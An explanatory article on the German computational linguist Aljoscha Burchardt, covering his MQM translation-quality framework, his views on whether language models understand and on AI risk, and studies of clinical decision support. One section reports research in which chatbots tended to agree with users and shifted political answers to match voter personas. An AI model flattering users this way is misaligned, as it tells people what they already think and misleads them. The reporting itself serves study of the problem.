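# Aljoscha Burchardt on language models, AI risk and regulation

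## Burchardt's career and his work on translation quality

Aljoscha Burchardt is a German computational linguist at the Berlin site of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). His main contribution to research is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for judging a translation by marking each error, its type and its severity. He developed it with two colleagues in the early 2010s. He has also served as an expert on the German parliament's study commission on AI, and he co-hosts the podcast "KI – und jetzt?" ("AI – and now?"). He often comments in public on what large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) understand, how dangerous they are and how Europe should regulate them.

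Aljoscha Burchardt earned his doctorate in computational linguistics at Saarland University and then coordinated the "E-Learning 2.0" research centre at the Technical University of Darmstadt, according to his speaker biography, Silbersalz Festival's *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt*. It lists his current roles at DFKI as principal researcher, research fellow and deputy site director. An older biography, Weizenbaum Institute's *Dr. Aljoscha Burchardt*, lists him as manager of DFKI's Language Technology Lab and a former fellow of the Weizenbaum Institute.

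Burchardt started out in semantics. Researchers had expected programs to get better at judging whether one sentence follows from another if they drew on FrameNet, a database of who does what to whom in typical situations. The programs did not improve as expected, and nobody quite knew why. In *FATE*, Burchardt and Pennacchiotti (2008) built a hand-annotated collection of examples so that others could find out. In much of his later work, he also goes back to the individual sentences when a numerical result is disappointing or misleading.

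### DFKI and where its money comes from

DFKI began in 1988 as a non-profit public-private partnership. According to its *Company Profile*, it has about 960 researchers and administrators, plus 600 graduate students, working on more than 560 projects.

On a 2018 conference panel, published as a transcript in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), Burchardt said that DFKI "gets no basic funding" (translated) and has to win all its money from grant programmes and industry contracts. Pay rules also cap its salaries. He complained that Silicon Valley trades the big names of AI like football stars, while DFKI offers a junior researcher what a primary-school teacher earns. DFKI's funding is relevant because, on the same panel, he wished for an education and research budget similar to the one for armaments.

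Formally, his statement still holds. DFKI's June 2026 entry in the parliamentary lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), repeats that the centre has no institutional base funding. But in 2022 the federal research ministry agreed to pay up to €11 million a year for seven years, and the states that host DFKI promised the same amount, according to DFKI's *Successful evaluation* (2022). DFKI must spend this money on specific projects of application-oriented basic research, but it can use it for topics beyond the projects it wins in competition, which is a good part of what base funding lets other institutes do. His remark that all the money comes from the open market is therefore more accurate for 2018 than for the years since.

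The register entry lists 22 public grants for 2025, totalling about €71 million. The research ministry gave €25.5 million, the economics ministry €9.1 million and the European Commission €8.6 million; six federal states together gave nearly €18 million. DFKI's annual accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, show total output of €93.8 million for the year, staff costs of €72.1 million and a surplus of just under €48,000. The two documents may record income differently, but public money clearly pays for most of the work, perhaps three quarters of it.

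Companies have a say in DFKI through its supervisory board. DFKI lists delegates from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Volkswagen, among others, alongside delegates from ministries and universities. Oscar-Werner Reif of the life-science supplier Sartorius, a DFKI shareholder, has chaired the board since November 2025, as DFKI (2025) reported. These ties are relevant when Burchardt asks for public research money or talks about American technology companies, because his employer depends on public money and has several of those companies on its board. They are not evidence that anyone steers what he says.

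### From statistical systems to language models

When Burchardt began to publish on machine translation, around 2011, the leading systems were statistical. They learned from millions of human-translated sentence pairs which phrases tended to correspond, then assembled the most probable sequence in the other language. They did badly when words that belong together were far apart, as the parts of a German verb often are. Neural networks replaced them from about 2016. A neural network turns the source sentence into lists of numbers and writes the translation word by word, choosing each word based on the source and what it has already written. These translations were far more fluent. Large language models, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, followed. Developers train them on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to answer requests. They can translate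 without being built for it because their training text contained many languages.

Burchardt's own projects in those years took other approaches. DFKI's *Dr. phil. Aljoscha Burchardt* lists taraXÜ, which combined several kinds of translation system, and QTLeap, which aimed to translate through a deeper representation of meaning. Avramidis, Burchardt, Federmann and colleagues wrote in a 2012 paper on taraXÜ, *Involving Language Professionals in the Evaluation of Machine Translation*, that significant breakthroughs "only seem possible if human translators are taken into the loop". That forecast was wrong, since the breakthrough came from neural networks and more data, but the idea of involving translators has held up much better as a way to find out whether a system is any good.

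### What a single score hides

Developers in the statistical era mostly measured progress with automatic scores such as BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEU is cheap and fast, but it gives a correct translation a lower score for using different words and deducts very little for a missing "not". Burchardt, Lommel and Uszkoreit (2013), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, a set of conference slides, called such scores "totally different from human evaluation" and pointed out that they need a reference, so they cannot be used on a text that has never been translated. Burchardt, Harris and colleagues, in *Towards a Systematic and Human-Informed Paradigm for High-Quality Machine Translation*, added that it is hard to compare how much two equal gains in score improve quality.

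Human review also had problems. Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt (2014), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, give the example of a translation from English into Korean, which has many levels of formality. If the client has not specified the level, one competent reviewer may find the text very good and another may find it inadequate. The translation industry had tried to remove such differences of taste with fixed lists of errors, including one with 25 types for software and documents and another with seven for car service manuals. Companies then adapted the lists to their own needs, and a text that scored 99% on one might score 93% on another.

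MQM, which came out of the EU-funded project QTLaunchPad, is a shared vocabulary from which users build their own metrics. They can still compare results where those metrics overlap. Lommel and colleagues name Burchardt, who managed QTLaunchPad work at DFKI, as one of three "primary developers". Arle Lommel, another of the three, had earlier worked for the industry body behind the 25-type list. He and Alan Melby drew up the definition of quality on which MQM rests: a good translation has the accuracy and fluency that its audience and purpose require and meets whatever else the parties agreed.

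### How MQM turns errors into a number

The evaluator first chooses which kinds of error count. By October 2014 the catalogue held 114 issue types, arranged in a tree so that a reviewer can mark "grammar" in general or a particular kind of grammatical mistake. Nobody should use them all, and Lommel, Burchardt and Uszkoreit (2013), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics*, expected most users to pick no more than twelve. The choice depends on the translation's purpose. An omission is normally an error, but subtitles have to leave things out, and a service manual doesn't need good style.

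Most types fall under accuracy (whether the translation carries the content of the source) or fluency (whether it is good text in its own language). The authors added a less usual heading, verity, for texts that do not fit the world in which people will read them. Their example is an American manual that correctly describes an earth wire as bare copper. A faithful German translation would mislead its readers, because in Germany the wire has green and yellow insulation. Reviewers using MQM can record this problem without blaming the translator.

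The reviewer then gives each error a severity. A minor error does not affect meaning or usability. A major error does, but leaves the text usable. A critical error makes part of the text unfit for its purpose. The default weights are 1, 5 and 10:

penalty = (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) ÷ number of words

The penalty, as a percentage, comes off a starting score of 100.

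Suppose a translated 100-word passage from a washing-machine manual says "rear panel" where the source says "side panel". This sends the reader to the wrong place but leaves the instructions usable, so it counts as a major error, with a weight of 5. The passage also has a misspelled word and a missing comma, which are minor errors with a weight of 1 each. The total is 7 penalty points per 100 words, which gives a score of 93. If the reviewer also checks the source and finds a misspelling that the translator corrected, the score rises to 94, because the formula gives credit for repairs. In a 200-word passage, the same three errors would lower the score by only 3.5 points.

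Another 100-word passage, with seven misspellings and every fact correct, would also score 93. So readers can learn no more about a translation's errors from an MQM score alone than from any other single number. The marked-up text behind the score is more useful, because readers can see from it that this passage needs a spellchecker and the other needs someone who knows washing machines. The weights are also partly a convention. Lommel and colleagues took them from the older industry list, and wrote in 2013 that their general validity was an unresolved question.

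### How researchers took it up

MQM was designed with translation companies in mind, and its use in research was modest until Freitag and colleagues published *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). By then, several research groups had claimed that machines translated as well as people, and critics had attributed some of those claims to poor human evaluation. Freitag and colleagues took ten top entries, including human translations, from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where competing systems translate the same texts. Professional translators who could see the whole document used a version of MQM to mark errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translations. For comparison, professionals and crowd workers also rated translations on a seven-point scale. The published collection covers more than 100,000 translated segments.

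The weights in this version differ slightly from the original ones. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) assigns a weight of 5 to a major error and 1 to a minor one, except for minor punctuation errors, which get 0.1. The missing comma in the washing-machine manual would count as 0.1 instead of 1, reducing the total from 7 to 6.1.

MQM proved more reliable than crowd workers' ratings, but reviewers using it still disagreed. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement between pairs of raters in the Freitag study was 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, where 1 would be perfect. These scores were clearly better than those of rival procedures, but they still show considerable disagreement among professionals with the same instructions, which is the problem MQM was designed to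 solve.

WMT nevertheless adopted MQM as the usual standard in its metrics task, which tests automatic scores against human judgement. For the 2022 round, Google paid eleven professional translators to mark errors in two language pairs, and the translation company Unbabel supplied four more for English–Russian. The 2023 paper describes prompting a language model to list major and minor errors as an MQM reviewer would. WMT's main translation contest has since come to use MQM less. In 2025 the organisers used a lighter procedure, Error Span Annotation, for most of the language pairs that people judged, and kept MQM for two. Annotators using the lighter procedure mark where each error is and how bad it is, then give an overall score, but they do not name the type of error. This saves labour but loses some of the diagnosis for which Burchardt and his colleagues built the catalogue.

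### A test made of difficult sentences

MQM finds the errors that occur in a given text, so a text without idioms gives no information about how well a system translates them. For the test suite that Burchardt developed with Vivien Macketanz, Eleftherios Avramidis and others at DFKI, language professionals deliberately wrote sentences containing what machines tend to get wrong. *Fine-grained evaluation of German-English Machine Translation based on a Test Suite* (Macketanz, Avramidis, Burchardt and colleagues, 2018) evaluates 16 systems on 5,000 such sentences, which cover 106 linguistic phenomena in 14 categories.

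The checking is partly automatic. Each sentence comes with text patterns that apply only to the part being tested. For a German sentence in the pluperfect, such as "Er hatte das Buch gelesen", a pattern might accept "had read" and reject "has read", however the system translates the rest. The 2020 round still took 45 hours of manual annotation.

*Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (Avramidis, Macketanz, Strohriegel and colleagues, 2020), which covers that round, shows best what the method adds. Two systems did significantly better than the others. Averaged across the phenomena, the best system of 2020 was not significantly better than the best of 2019, although most teams that returned with a new version had improved. The evaluation also identified weaknesses that developers can act on. Every system had trouble with idioms, the pluperfect and resultative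 constructions (as in "to hammer the metal flat"). Other problems, such as with quotation marks or words with several meanings, were specific to particular systems.

Those findings describe the systems of 2020 and are weak evidence about present language models. A collection of hard sentences also does not show how often ordinary users meet the problem or whether it matters to them. Gaudio, Burchardt and Branco (2016) had earlier examined that last question in *Evaluating Machine Translation in a Usage Scenario*, using material from a real technical-support chat in eight languages to test whether better translation technology led to better results in use.

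### From translation to the public

In recent years Burchardt has published less on translation and more on medical AI and chatbots. He co-wrote *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak, Jürgens and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave five chatbots opinionated statements and recorded whether the answers agreed. All five tended to agree with the user, some more than others.

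His public work predates ChatGPT. In 2018 he co-edited a book, "IT für soziale Inklusion" ("IT for social inclusion"), and on that year's panel he called himself an "Erklärbär", roughly an "explainer bear", who tries to show a wary public the other side of the technology. He later did this regularly on the podcast "KI – und jetzt?", which the Berlin-Brandenburg public broadcaster rbb and DFKI launched in 2023 with him and the journalist Nadia Kailouli as co-hosts. According to the programme's description on MyPodcastData's *KI* page, each episode starts from one case and has a guest who studies AI or works with it. The cases have included software that counts sea trout under water, a robot that paints walls and a planning tool for bakeries. The guests come from computer science, law, ethics, consulting and art.

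DFKI has announced a new season of the podcast, with the Saarland broadcaster SR as a third partner. In mid-June 2026 the programme ranked first in Apple's German technology chart for four consecutive days. Because DFKI co-produces it, the podcast is also publicity for Burchardt's employer. The episode notes consist mostly of questions and seldom give either host's answers, so they are poor evidence of what Burchardt himself thinks. However, a November 2023 item in "What the KI?!", the programme's slot for the absurd and entertaining side of AI, may hint at his views. It was a Max Planck Society article about computer scientists who had concluded that humans could not control a superintelligent machine.

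## Whether language models understand, and whether warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated

Burchardt thinks machines can act intelligently without being intelligent. He explained the distinction to his DFKI colleague Julia Ebert in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, an interview that the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) posted in April 2018. The interview also appeared in the institute's magazine for 2017, so he was talking about the systems of that time.

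### Acting intelligently and being intelligent

His main example was a statistical translation engine. It "doesn't 'know' why" a word suits a context, he said; "it simply does it". A program that labels photographs can identify a flower but cannot tell you what it smells like. A self-driving car brakes for an obstacle, whether that is a child or a plastic bag. By contrast, he said, a child who has seen three dogs has understood what a dog is, and machines were a long way from the common sense of a four-year-old. He had "not the faintest idea how we will ever get" to machines that know what they are doing in the way people do.

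These examples are not equally good. Knowing why a word fits is a weak test of understanding, because fluent speakers usually can't explain it either. Burchardt knows this. He told Ebert that he came to computational linguistics because everything his teachers taught about language seemed "soft", and his introductory slides list a first language, along with swimming, as implicit knowledge.

The flower and the plastic bag are better examples, because they concern a missing link between a label and the world. But present language models can describe the smell of a rose and explain why a driver should brake harder for a child. Burchardt could reply, perhaps rightly, that they only recombine what people have written about roses and children. However, if no answer a machine gives could count as evidence of understanding, then saying that it lacks understanding doesn't help predict what it will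 be able to do, which matters a good deal for the argument about risk.

He uses a much looser standard when he defines AI. In *KI, ML, LLM* (2024), slides for a media company's AI week, Burchardt says "by way of a definition" that AI systems seem intelligent to us and have a certain freedom in how they solve the task (translated). He had used the same wording in *Ethik und KI* (2022), slides for a conference talk almost five months before ChatGPT came out. This definition doesn't require understanding. A satnav and a spellchecker qualify, and he lists both as everyday AI. With Ebert, he had set a stricter standard, saying he would be tempted to call a machine intelligent only if it combined several abilities, such as language understanding, awareness of its surroundings, planning and learning.

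Two slides in the 2024 deck contain claims that contradict his earlier view. One describes the human being as a "highly complex biochemical algorithm" (translated), with no fundamental difference from a machine. The other states that humans suffer even more than algorithms from insufficient data and faulty programming. He is most likely presenting another writer's thesis for discussion, since both slides include a picture from an online shop, probably a book cover, and he headed the second "Food for thought".

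The technical slides are a better guide to what he believes. In them he contrasts an "idealistic view" of computational linguistics with what programs do in practice. Ideally, a program would work out a sentence's grammar, then its meaning, then the speaker's purpose. He illustrates the step of working out meaning with elephants. A red elephant is in both the set of red things and the set of elephants. A small elephant is harder to interpret because it is still a large animal, and an alleged elephant may not be an elephant at all. A program that understood these phrases would need to treat the three adjectives differently.

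Burchardt writes that actual language technology does "shallow processing" (translated) at the surface of words, with very little knowledge of the world and hardly any of language. Older programs counted how often words such as "mouse" or "cat" occurred in each text and ignored word order, so they easily missed a "not". Neural networks represent a word by the words that tend to surround it. He says they are very flexible but allow little control.

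A neural network may have a grammar even though nobody writes grammar rules or facts into it by hand, just as native speakers have one without ever opening a grammar book. Burchardt isn't strict about the word "understanding" either. On a slide about the future in the same deck, he promises "multimodal understanding of context" (translated).

### Plausible text

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Burchardt explained it to the public in *ChatGPT*, a series of short videos from AI Campus. According to the fact-checking site Mimikama, he told the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger that ChatGPT sometimes answers like a "precocious child", in that it sounds confident and convincing but often gets the facts wrong.

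By May 2024 he was advising people to choose their words more carefully. ChatGPT is no "oracle" or "truth machine" (translated), he wrote, and one shouldn't say that it made a mistake unless its text is implausible. A month later, in the slides *Ethische KI in einer unmoralischen Welt?* (2024), he listed other metaphors, such as "learning system" and "the system decides" (translated), next to Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chat program Eliza, under the heading "attribution". Eliza mostly reflected its users' sentences back to them, but some users still attributed understanding to it. The same objection could be made to the "precocious child" metaphor.

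His advice about mistakes is useful for someone about to copy a chatbot's answer into a report, but it is less convincing as a description of the product. In his own diagram of how ChatGPT is made, training on hundreds of billions of words is only the bottom layer. The layers above it are training on tens of thousands of hand-written prompts, training to make the model harmless, and curation. Developers add these layers because they want more than plausible text. When the model then gives a false answer to a factual question, it has failed at what they trained it to do, so "mistake" seems a fair word.

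He mostly recommends modest uses, such as shortening, translating or sorting texts, drafting replies, and getting past a blank page. He demonstrated them with a workshop at the federal government's press office. A chatbot wrote the agenda, the invitation and a poem in the style of the comic poet Heinz Erhardt. It then wrote to the head of department, first as a conservative employee who wanted to get out of the workshop and then as an enthusiast desperate to attend. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation that interviewed him, he also takes a middle position on the environmental impact of such models, between critics of their energy and water use and people who expect AI to save resources.

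### Chatbots that agree with the user

The two letters to the head of department are harmless, but a model that will write for any side may also tell each user what that user already thinks. Researchers call this sycophancy. Burchardt's *Large Language Models Are Echo Chambers* reports that five chatbots tended to agree with statements from Twitter, whatever the topic and whichever side the statement took.

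A second study, *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect* (Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model's answers change when it is told who is asking. Burchardt co-authored the study, which drew on Maximilian Bleick's bachelor's thesis. The researchers took 96 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a public website that compares users' opinions with the parties' positions. They also assembled 54 personas, short self-descriptions of supporters of the six main parties in the Bundestag. They based 30 on real politicians' biographies and had language models invent the other 24, with instructions not to mention the party.

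Each model first rated every statement ten times without a persona, on a scale from 1 ("fully disagree") to 5 ("fully agree"). It then rated each statement once for each persona, which makes 5,184 prompts. Six of the nine models gave usable answers. The researchers counted a switch when the new answer matched the position of the persona's party and the original answer had not. Most models switched about 10% of the time, but Vicuna switched only 2% of the time.

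Burchardt's slides showed the result by party. Personas of the right-wing populist AfD score highest at 23.6%, followed by the CDU at 18.26%, and the SPD comes last at 11.36%. The six parties' percentages add up to 100, so they are evidently shares of all the switches, not the chance that a persona changes an answer. An even split would give each party 16.7%. If about a tenth of answers switch overall, an AfD persona changes very roughly one answer in seven and an SPD persona one in fifteen.

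Bleick and colleagues offer a less alarming explanation for the AfD result. The models' default answers lean slightly to the left and are closest to the SPD's positions, so an AfD persona has many more answers to change than an SPD persona. Testing whether models adopt the AfD's positions more readily would require dividing each party's switches by the number of statements on which the model had originally disagreed with it. Some switches probably also happened by chance, since the models' answers varied from run to run and each persona was tried only once. Tests with politically neutral personas would have shown how many switches to expect from chance.

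A model that switches its answer to a political question after reading the user's self-description may be flattering the user, or it may be taking the description as a request to answer in character. The study measured chatbots' answers, not whether people's opinions hardened, so the echo chamber is an inference.

The models were small or medium-sized open ones that are now well out of date. *GermanPartiesQA* repeated the exercise on a larger scale, testing six commercial models with political personas on 418 statements from 11 elections. Personas could steer the answers there too, but the researchers attributed this to the models adapting to the context they were given, not to sycophancy. Other research supports the broader claim that chatbots are too agreeable. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that offer more than one viewpoint, treats excessive agreeableness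 as well documented and traces it to the training that makes chatbots helpful and engaging. So Burchardt was right to worry about it in 2024, and the harm doesn't depend on whether the chatbot understands politics.

### The "disconnect" of 2018

Burchardt's best-known comments on larger dangers are older. In a 2018 panel discussion printed in FIfF-Kommunikation, the moderator, Constanze Kurz of the hacker association Chaos Computer Club, spoke of a "disconnect" between what researchers know about machine learning and what the population fears. Burchardt took up the word, saying that people in his group were trying to raise the precision of a program that finds proper names in texts from perhaps 70% to 80%, and that student assistants had to annotate 80,000 documents for it. Colleagues in robotics were working on how a robot can hand someone an object without dropping it on their foot. He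 called this work "so far away" (translated) from people's visions of killer robots and a surveillance state. He thought the public imagined AI as being like genetically modified maize, which spreads everywhere once someone has thrown it on a field.

But Burchardt also said that people had reservations "with good reason" (translated), and mentioned jobs and data protection. He took weapons more seriously than the remark on killer robots suggests. He said that DFKI had decided against research for warfare, but that others would develop such things and one had to "take some position on the threat" (translated). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that armed machines are a distant vision.

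Public warnings became much more drastic in 2023. In March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In May, about 350 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Graphic News reported in *Experten der Künstlichen Intelligenz warnen vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2023).

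Burchardt seems not to have commented publicly on either warning. The closest material is the November 2023 podcast item on whether humans could control a superintelligent machine. The episode notes on MyPodcastData list it as "research group investigates apocalypse through AI" (translated), directly above Burchardt's recommendation of an introduction to science fiction. The tone is amused, but an editor may have written the line, so it can't be taken as his answer to the warnings.

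### How far the sceptical argument gets

A sceptic about catastrophe could build an argument from Burchardt's remarks. It would have three premises, and he holds them to different degrees:

- Present systems imitate intelligent behaviour without understanding it. He said this plainly to Ebert and repeated it more cautiously in 2024.
- Actual research is a long way from the systems people fear. He said this on the 2018 panel.
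- Fear keeps society from dealing with the tasks in front of it. He said something narrower, that public reservations were a "big blocker" (translated) to spending money on AI. The reservations he listed concerned things like jobs and data protection. Extinction wasn't among them.

The conclusion, that the warnings of 2023 were exaggerated, is not one he has drawn in public.

A language model's lack of understanding does little to show that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated, because how much harm a system can do depends on what it is able to do. The car in Burchardt's own example is more dangerous because it can't tell a child from a plastic bag. On persuasion, *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites a 2026 study in which chatbots often did better than professional debaters, who had an incentive to win, at changing people's political opinions. Whether the chatbots understood the subject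 as a human would makes little difference to the people they persuaded.

A more careful sceptic would say that a machine without common sense will fail at any long and difficult task, including one that would cause a catastrophe. This argument is reasonable, and it was a natural one in 2018, but it is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, so it depends on how far research has come.

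That forecast has held up badly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the most famous problems in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct the next day, using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This came eight years after Burchardt gave his example of finding names in texts. Claude is a product of the data-hungry approach, which Burchardt had also said on the panel was picking the "low-hanging fruit" (translated) of AI.

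The proof is strong evidence against "far away" as a general statement about AI, but only weak evidence that a system could or would escape human control. A mathematician guided the work, and mathematics is unusually well suited to trial and error, because a computer can reject a wrong step and the model can try again. There is no such checker for seizing power or releasing a pathogen.

The 2018 contrast between calm researchers and a frightened public has also weakened. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their signatures don't prove that they are right, but they make it hard to argue that people who work on AI every day aren't worried. Even in 2018, Burchardt may have been generalising from the wrong laboratories. Karen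 Ullrich, a doctoral student in machine learning on the same panel, said that almost all of the most ambitious projects she knew of were in the giant companies.

The remaining worry is that fear gets in the way of useful work. In Germany, some people who took the warnings seriously wanted more research. The AI researcher Holger Hoos signed the March 2023 letter. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he says the pause it called for should be used to understand the weaknesses of current systems and find out what rules they need. The title is his own demand, so in his case at least, concern was not a "blocker" to spending.

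Reinhard Heil, who studies the consequences of technology in Karlsruhe, interviewed the science-fiction writer Karl von Wendt about the possibility that AI could escape control and endanger all of humanity. Heil describes von Wendt as an activist on the subject. Heil then led a project on the same question at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS). According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the project ran from 2024 to 2025 and was to assess the arguments and survey experts. It was funded by the federal research ministry, which is also DFKI's largest public funder. The ministry evidently considered the question worth funding, but this did not mean it endorsed the fear.

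### The Gießen lecture

The most recent evidence of Burchardt's own view is JLU Gießen's *KI, Gestaltung und Diskurskultur* (2026), which announces a lecture at the university on 30 November 2026. Its subtitle borrows the "risks and side effects" warning from German medicine advertisements. He argues there that AI is not going away and is quickly becoming "the operating system of the public and private sphere" (translated), by which he means access to information, communication and decisions. He asks whether people are prepared to shape the technology to serve their values, and he names happiness, a lively democracy, education, science and an economy that can pay for it all.

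His emphasis has clearly changed since 2018. On the panel he tried to calm people by describing how small the steps in research were, and complained that Germans had no positive vision of the technology. Now he takes it for granted that AI will be part of most areas of life and doubts whether society is ready. Andreas Dengel, a managing director of Burchardt's employer, DFKI, similarly writes that the future of AI depends less on how intelligent machines become than on whether people give them enough orientation and feedback and embed them in society.

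There is little sign that he has changed his mind about whether language models understand. He planned to begin the lecture by comparing human and machine learning, using the example of the child with the three dogs. In the announcement, he asks how people want to live and work with AI, or without it, which assumes that people will still be deciding. He also doesn't ask about loss of control over AI.

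## Explanations and human control of automated decisions

Burchardt thinks people must keep control of automated decisions, because machines act intelligently without common sense. In his 2018 interview with Ebert, he discussed explanations, the power to overrule a machine, and trust. A person can have any one of these without the others.

An explanation tells someone why a system produced a particular result. Burchardt's example was skin-cancer screening, where an algorithm draws on thousands of earlier birthmarks and returns a score without reasons. He hoped the next generation of systems would show how colour or shape had affected the score, which is the aim of "explainable AI". He said even that would be far from a medical or biological explanation.

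The dermatologist can overrule the score whether or not it comes with reasons. She can weigh it with what else she knows about the patient and make her own diagnosis. Burchardt called for such a "human in the loop", a person who reviews a machine's result before it takes effect. This person has little control if she has no time, no other information or no authority to disagree.

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system, and it can be misplaced. Burchardt had seen translators lose confidence in a machine after one very stupid mistake, even if it would have translated the next 100 sentences perfectly. He thought this reaction would be sensible with a human translator but not with a machine. A record of the machine's errors, such as the marked-up text behind an MQM score, is a better basis for deciding whether to trust it than one bad sentence.

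### The insurance story

Someone at a big insurance company told Burchardt about an algorithm for deciding whom to insure. The company described applicants by hundreds of features, such as income, living conditions and other policies, and trained the algorithm on its staff's past decisions. The algorithm learned to reproduce those decisions quite well, but the company later found that the algorithm used only one feature, where the applicant lived. It tended to turn down people from poor neighbourhoods. The story is second-hand, and Burchardt named neither the company nor the kind of insurance, so it is best treated as an illustration.

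In an invented example, the company has 1,000 past applications from two districts, A and B, and the algorithm learns the rule "accept A, refuse B".

| District | Applications | Accepted by staff | Accepted by the rule | Matching decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 | 500 | 450 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 |

The rule matches 900 of the 1,000 decisions, or 90%, but it refuses all 50 people in B whom the staff had accepted and accepts all 50 in A whom they had refused. Checking the accuracy for each district wouldn't reveal this, because it is 90% in both. The developer would have to check how many of the people accepted by staff the rule also accepts, which is all of them in A and none in B.

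An explanation would immediately show that only the district counts. A tester could also find this out without opening the program, by changing the address on an application and seeing whether the answer changes. Burchardt wanted machines to give reasons "so that we could decide whether it was a good reason", and people would still have to decide that. The address may account for most of the risk in flood insurance, but in life insurance it is more likely a stand-in for income. The explanation also wouldn't settle whether the staff had been right to refuse 450 people in B. Deleting the address might not help, since the program could partly infer it from the other features.

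Burchardt wanted human control "especially in single, potentially problematic machine decisions". But a reviewer who checked refusals of people from B one at a time against the staff's old standards would agree with nine out of ten. No single file would show that the rule never accepts anyone from B, so somebody also has to look at the totals.

### Why a smartphone needs no reasons

In the same interview, Burchardt compared deep learning to other technologies that people use without understanding them. He said he doesn't know how his smartphone works inside but accepts it "because it does what I want". This is hard to reconcile with his wish for machines that give reasons.

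People want an insurance decision or a cancer diagnosis explained partly because more is at stake. But they also accept high-stakes technology that nobody can fully explain, if there is other good evidence for it. Patients take medicines whose workings aren't fully understood, because trials have shown that they help. Burchardt himself said that certificates and tests tell us what to expect of physical objects.

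Who notices a mistake and who is harmed by it matter more. A phone's owner usually notices when it fails. The insurance algorithm did roughly what the insurer wanted, but it harmed the applicants. The insurer wouldn't notice that it had wrongly refused an applicant, because she never becomes a customer, so it never learns whether she would have made a claim. Reasons for a decision are most useful in cases like hers, where she could use them to challenge a mistake that nobody else would notice.

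### Did doctors do better with the machine?

Burchardt has co-authored several medical studies that are a better test of human review than the insurance story. Each had at least eight authors, so the conclusions aren't his alone.

In *Evaluation of a clinical decision support system*, Roller, Mayrdorfer and colleagues (2022) tested a program for kidney transplant patients at the Charité hospital in Berlin. They built it from the records of 1,516 patients to predict whether a transplanted kidney would be rejected or fail within 90 days. Doctors saw a risk score, a traffic-light colour and the features that had influenced the score. The features gave them the modest kind of explanation Burchardt had hoped for in 2018, and they were free to ignore the result.

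Four junior and four senior doctors each judged 15 cases without the program and then 15 others with it. Together they judged the same 120 cases with and without the program. The researchers measured how often a patient who later had the problem received a higher risk estimate than one who did not. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Outcome | Program alone | Doctors alone | Doctors with the program |
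|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney failure | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Rejection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The doctors did not do better with the program, although their estimates moved towards its scores. On rejection, the junior doctors' performance rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the senior doctors' fell from 0.71 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. These figures come from only four doctors in each group, and the researchers could not explain the difference between the groups. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) similarly reports that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists.

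Doctors alone predicted 12 of the 25 rejections in the test, and the program predicted 14. They caught partly different patients, so together they found 19. Doctors who could see the program's score predicted only 8, all of which the program or the unaided doctors had also found. Combining the two independent judgements therefore found many more rejections than showing doctors the program's score, but about two in three of the combined warnings were wrong.

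Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing works without the doctor*, interviewed 14 doctors, half of them junior, after they had tried the program. The doctors said that responsibility stayed with them. They wanted clinical studies showing that such a system worked and enough explanation to pass on to patients, but they didn't expect to follow every step of the calculation. Many preferred to form their own view before looking at the score, and one said that otherwise "one becomes so lazy in thinking".

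Another doctor ignored the program when its result seemed completely absurd. That is reasonable if the program is wrong, but a risk that the doctor has overlooked may also look absurd at first. The interviews are better evidence of how doctors want to work than of how they actually work. The doctors interviewed described keeping a critical distance, but in the experiment the junior doctors' estimates had moved clearly towards the program's.

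### The PRIMA-AI trial

A randomised trial, PRIMA-AI, has tested a later version of the program in ordinary care. Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues published the results in May 2026 in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*. They assigned 76 patients with poorly working transplants either to usual care or to care in which doctors could also see the predicted risk of losing the kidney within a year. They hoped that a high score would prompt doctors to discuss dialysis or another transplant in good time.

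The program made no measurable difference. Of the patients whose doctors had it, 39% recalled such a conversation, compared with 40% of the others. Its predictions were good, scoring 0.92 on the scale used in the earlier study. But only one doctor reported using the program at every visit, and the rest used it at 30% of visits or fewer. The doctors mentioned a lack of time, no immediate consequence for treatment, and having to open a separate tab.

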